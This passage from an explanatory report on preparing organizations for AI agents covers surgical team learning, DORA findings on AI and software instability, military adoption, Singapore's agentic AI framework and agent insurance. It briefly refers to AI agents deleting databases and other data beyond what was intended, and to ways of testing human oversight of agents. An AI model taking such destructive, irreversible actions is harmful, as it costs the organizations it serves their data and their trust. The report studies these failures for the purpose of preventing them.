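The successful teams used practice sessions and early operations to create psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without being punished or embarrassed. Nurses and technicians needed it to tell a surgeon that something looked wrong. Cath Lab Digest (2002), in its introduction to an interview with Amy Edmondson, contrasted teams whose attitude was "We can do it together" with teams in which one person did the work and an interchangeable group assisted. With an AI agent, the equivalent would be a junior employee feeling free to halt a run that looks wrong to them.

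This is good evidence about adoption but weaker evidence about accidents, because a hospital that tried the operation, decided it was too risky for its patients and stopped would count as a failure. Interviewees also knew how well the operation was going at their hospital, which may have influenced how they remembered the rehearsals.

*Framing for Learning* (Edmondson, 2003) identifies factors that an organization can change. It notes that earlier research had attributed success to management support, spare resources and previous experience with innovation. A hospital can schedule a rehearsal much sooner than it can build up experience with innovation.

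A companion study, *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning* (Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2001), analyzed operating times for 660 patients at the same hospitals. Teams generally got faster with experience, but some hospitals improved much more than others from the same number of operations. In the learning curve described earlier, this means that b, the speed of learning, differed between hospitals.

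Such differences can outweigh experience. Suppose the first operation takes six hours at two hospitals, and b is 0.05 at one and 0.2 at the other. After 50 operations, the times are

6 × 50^−0.05 ≈ 4.9 hours and 6 × 50^−0.2 ≈ 2.7 hours.

The faster learner's operating time falls below 4.9 hours on its third operation. INFORMS's *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001) quotes the researchers as saying that an organization can outperform more experienced rivals if it makes better use of its opportunities to learn. Operating time does not measure harm, though, and a team could also get faster by working less carefully.

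### Learning from failure

Teams also have to learn from things that go wrong. *Learning from My Successes and Others’ Failure* (2013) used ten years of data on 71 surgeons, who performed more than 6,500 operations with a new heart surgery technology. Surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. One explanation, from attribution theory in psychology, is that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, but look for real causes when somebody else fails.

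Organizations may be better than individuals at learning from their own failures. In a 2010 study of orbital rocket launches, the management scholars Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organizations learned more from failures than from successes. One possible reason is that a lost rocket usually leads to a formal inquiry by people other than those whose work failed.

Both findings suggest that someone from outside the team should lead accident reviews, and that organizations should share accident reports, as the Pittsburgh hospital did with the Seattle one. However, neither study tested what happens when an organization introduces formal reviews.

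Medicine offers a larger-scale precedent in the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims from anesthesia and turned them into advice on best practice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) credits the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply. Monitoring equipment also improved over the same period, so the project explains only part of the decline.

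### Software teams that use AI

The largest surveys on AI and software stability come from DORA, a research program at Google Cloud. DORA measures instability by asking people how often their software releases need immediate repair and how many releases are unplanned fixes after an incident. Most of these failures are much smaller than the loss of a database, but they are the closest thing to accidents that the surveys measure.

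DORA's 2024 survey had about 3,000 respondents, according to TechTarget (2025). For every 25% increase in AI adoption, DORA estimated 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput (the speed and volume of releases). *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (DORA, 2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. Heavier users of AI now reported higher throughput, but still more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput had improved before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

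DORA tested the idea that instability matters less when a team can fix its mistakes quickly, and found no support for it. Unstable releases were associated with worse products and more burnout regardless of how much people used AI.

DORA also tested 15 practices that might improve the results of using AI, and found good evidence that seven of them strengthened AI's association with benefits such as better products or more effective teams. The seven include a clear AI policy, working in small batches and strong version control (keeping a record of changes so that a team can undo them). DORA does not report that any of the seven weakened AI's association with instability.

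Two of the results concern recovery. AI use was more strongly associated with team performance where people often used their tools to undo changes, although DORA states that relying on these rollbacks does not directly reduce instability. Teams with good internal platforms, the shared tools on which a company's developers build, reported slightly more instability than others. DORA suggests that such teams accept more small failures because they can recover easily. If so, better recovery could increase the number of accidents while reducing the total harm, and an organization that only counted accidents would wrongly conclude that things had got worse.

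These associations are weak evidence of cause. Suppose AI has no effect on stability, but teams in a hurry both use more AI and release more carelessly. Take 50 hurried teams, whose releases fail 20% of the time, and 50 careful teams, whose releases fail 10% of the time. If 40 of the hurried teams and 20 of the careful teams use AI heavily, the average failure rates are

- heavy users: (40 × 20% + 20 × 10%) ÷ 60 ≈ 16.7%
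- light users: (10 × 20% + 30 × 10%) ÷ 40 = 12.5%

Heavy users' failure rate would be a third higher, even though AI had no effect. DORA adjusts for differences it can measure, but a survey rarely captures how hurried a team is. The same person reports both the AI use and the failures, so that person's mood can affect both answers.

The 2025 measure of adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how often they use it and how much they trust its output. People who trust the output may check it less, so part of the association with instability could reflect weak checking. DORA says in a footnote that it no longer calls its results "effects" and now treats them as comparisons, but it still writes in its summary that AI adoption "increases" instability.

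### Grading the evidence

The table grades seven preconditions by the strongest kind of evidence in the studies and cases described so far. In an experiment, researchers change the precondition and hold everything else constant. In a comparison, they study different organizations, or one organization before and after a change. "Case only" means that accidents happened where the precondition was missing, but there was no comparison group.

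| Precondition | Evidence | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | Experiment | Checks on an agent's tools allowed less harm than written instructions did | Offline rebuilds; the two safeguards ran on different sets of accidents |
| Local testing | Comparison | Militaries that tested a concept first kept their innovations; Packard's hospital ran its system alongside paper, and deaths fell | Few cases; other changes at the same time |
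| Staged release | Comparison, inconclusive | Limited hospital launches reduced drug errors about as much as hospital-wide ones | Average errors say little about rare disasters |
| Trained supervision | Comparison | Predator mishaps attributed to operators fell after retraining | The retraining followed an unusually bad run |
| Rehearsed halt | Case only | Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system; OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin a shutdown | No similar organizations that had rehearsed |
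| Tested recovery | Case only for accidents; survey for performance | GitLab and PocketOS had backups that failed them; DORA links rollbacks to team performance | Recovery limits harm but does not prevent accidents |
| Incident review | Comparison | Surgeons learned from colleagues' failures, and rocket builders from their own | Neither study tested formal reviews |

A precondition with a low grade can still be important. No trial is needed to show that a company with no usable backup cannot restore its data. But it is unknown how much rehearsing a halt or a recovery adds to having a written plan, and whether the benefit justifies the staff time.

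The preconditions also reduce harm in different ways. Expected harm is

accidents × average harm per accident.

Training and local testing mainly make accidents less likely, while halts and recovery reduce the damage from each one. Limited authority can do both, since an agent that can delete only 100 records has fewer ways to cause an accident and does less damage when it causes one.

A hosting company could run the missing experiment by switching on a deletion delay for a random half of its customers and comparing how many in each group lose data. Serious losses are rare, so the experiment would have to be large. If 2 in 1,000 customers lost data each year and the delay halved that, the company would need roughly 23,500 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large supplier could learn this from its own records, but few organizations that use agents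 could.

### Learning only through use

If routines form through practice, as Nelson and Winter held, an organization can hardly perfect them before it starts using agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is partly consistent with this view. It states that organizations cannot anticipate every risk, and therefore recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring.

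But the surgical teams show that institutions can both prepare beforehand and learn through use. They rehearsed before the first patient and kept learning during real operations. Hospitals with equal experience still learned at different rates. Rehearsal can reveal some problems, such as a console that does not respond or that nobody knows whom to call.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting can also do harm. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, former Army aviation officer Steckler (2026) recalls that American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently asked for mine-resistant vehicles, which arrived years late. Hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of the delay.

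Steckler also gives examples of the harm haste can do. In Vietnam, the military rushed out the M-16 rifle, which was highly prone to failure. In the Second World War, the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before it finished testing the plane, and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire.

Long testing does not guarantee safety either. The Navy first flew the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2013 and did not clear it for operations until 2019, but a series of accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020.

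Whether to wait depends on the sums involved. Waiting pays if

(risk now − risk after preparation) × loss > monthly benefit × months of delay + cost of preparation.

Suppose an agent would save a company $20,000 a month, and two months of preparation costing $10,000 would reduce the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 2%. Including the two months of lost savings, preparation costs $50,000. If an accident would cost $1 million, preparation prevents $80,000 in expected losses, so the company should wait. If an accident would cost only $200,000, preparation prevents $16,000 in expected losses, so the company should start now. It could also give the agent read-only access to records during those two months, which would provide some of the benefit at much less risk.

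Ukraine made a similar calculation for drones and, Steckler reports, cut its testing and approval time from one or two years to as little as two weeks. The drones are so cheap that soldiers can abandon a model that fails. One soldier said, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." A company can take this approach with a coding agent working on a test copy of its customer database, where a failed experiment does little damage, but not with one working on the only copy.

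Much of the American delay has little to do with safety. The Army, for example, took 12 years to replace a fitness test. Steckler describes eight kinds of barrier, including cultural inertia, slow purchasing and weak industrial capacity, and argues for removing many of them while modernizing testing and oversight. An organization can therefore often save time without giving up testing.

Skipping preparation may also slow adoption, because people avoid tools they don't trust. In 2024, the captain of a U.S. warship facing attacks from Houthi forces in Yemen delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler attributes this to a lack of doctrine and training.

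Steckler's account of the Army's attempt to pair Shadow drones with Apache helicopters shows how hard it can be to learn that something isn't working. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the program until 2025. It even named his squadron the top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Steckler recommends anonymous channels for reporting failing systems, which serve much the same purpose as the surgical teams' willingness to speak up.

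### Habit and small budgets

Over time, people tend to approve an agent's actions out of habit. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more of its work automatically, and a person who clicks "yes" 200 times a day will probably stop reading the requests. IMDA therefore reserves human approval for significant steps, such as irreversible actions, and asks organizations to audit regularly whether the oversight still works. It suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond.

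An override rate is hard to interpret alone. If a reviewer rejects only one request in 1,000, either the agent makes very few bad requests or the reviewer has stopped checking them. A company can tell the difference by planting some requests that a careful reviewer should reject. If the reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. This estimate is imprecise, but a test of that size would expose a reviewer who approves everything. The planted requests must not take effect if someone approves them.

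Even an attentive reviewer needs the right information, which Grigorev lacked at DataTalks.Club. Limiting an agent's authority is more robust than requiring human approval because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention at the critical moment.

Small organizations can't afford to staff a watch day and night, and independent American hospitals are much less likely than members of large systems to test predictive AI for accuracy. But some preconditions take little work. A read-only credential may take a few minutes to set up, and Grigorev's test of the nightly backup runs automatically. Suppliers can provide other preconditions by default, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay to deletion requests from programs.

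A small organization that cannot afford the routine a use depends on can choose a less demanding use. For example, a shop with no one to supervise refunds can let an agent draft them and have the owner send them each evening. This is less convenient for the shop and may give larger competitors an advantage. Better defaults from suppliers would reduce these disadvantages more than advice to hire staff would.

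### What official frameworks ask for

Singapore launched its framework on January 22, 2026. Its digital ministry presented it as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework groups its recommendations under four headings:

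- Assess and limit the risks first. Organizations should consider what the agent can do and whether anyone can reverse it, and restrict its access to tools and outside systems.
- Keep people accountable. They should divide responsibilities clearly between their own staff and their suppliers, and define the steps that need human approval.
- Use technical controls. Before release, they should test whether the agent completes tasks accurately, follows policies and uses its tools properly. They should also manage later changes, since a small change can have a large effect in a complex system.
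- Help users act responsibly. Staff should know what the agent can do and which data it can reach, and should keep the skills to do the work themselves.

The framework also states that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. Its recommendations cover most of the preconditions in the table, including gradual rollout, for which the evidence is inconclusive. Gradual rollout is still sensible because it limits how much can go wrong at once, even if it doesn't make errors less frequent.

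Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The American trading rule that Knight broke was compulsory, which suggests that making such a framework compulsory would not be enough unless someone also showed that the controls worked.

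### What insurers could ask for

Insurers could demand such a demonstration before they sell a policy, but most have not yet adapted to agents. According to Trout and colleagues, most of insurers' exposure to agents is "silent coverage" under existing policies, such as cyber or professional liability policies, that don't mention agents or include a charge for them in the premium. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, and the policies that explicitly cover agents are new and inconsistent. Trout, the report's lead author, works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the market's growth.

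Insurers may also overestimate how well their policyholders manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed it adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

They recommend that insurers ask about an agent's safeguards and the staff's knowledge of AI. They also want insurers to run or require performance tests, simulated attacks and, where suitable, chaos testing, in which engineers break part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. Policyholders with better safeguards would pay lower premiums. After a major claim, the insurer could require a structured report on the causes before it settles.

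Insurance will be difficult to price because past claims go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. A premium based on last year's accidents would reflect agents that did much shorter tasks. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely on tests of the current system as well as on its history.

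They also suggest that insurers pool their incident data and work with model suppliers to track how much each policyholder uses AI. Insurers could then compare claims per unit of use between policyholders with and without a given safeguard, including those that had no accidents. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because careful companies might choose better safeguards and also have fewer accidents for other reasons.
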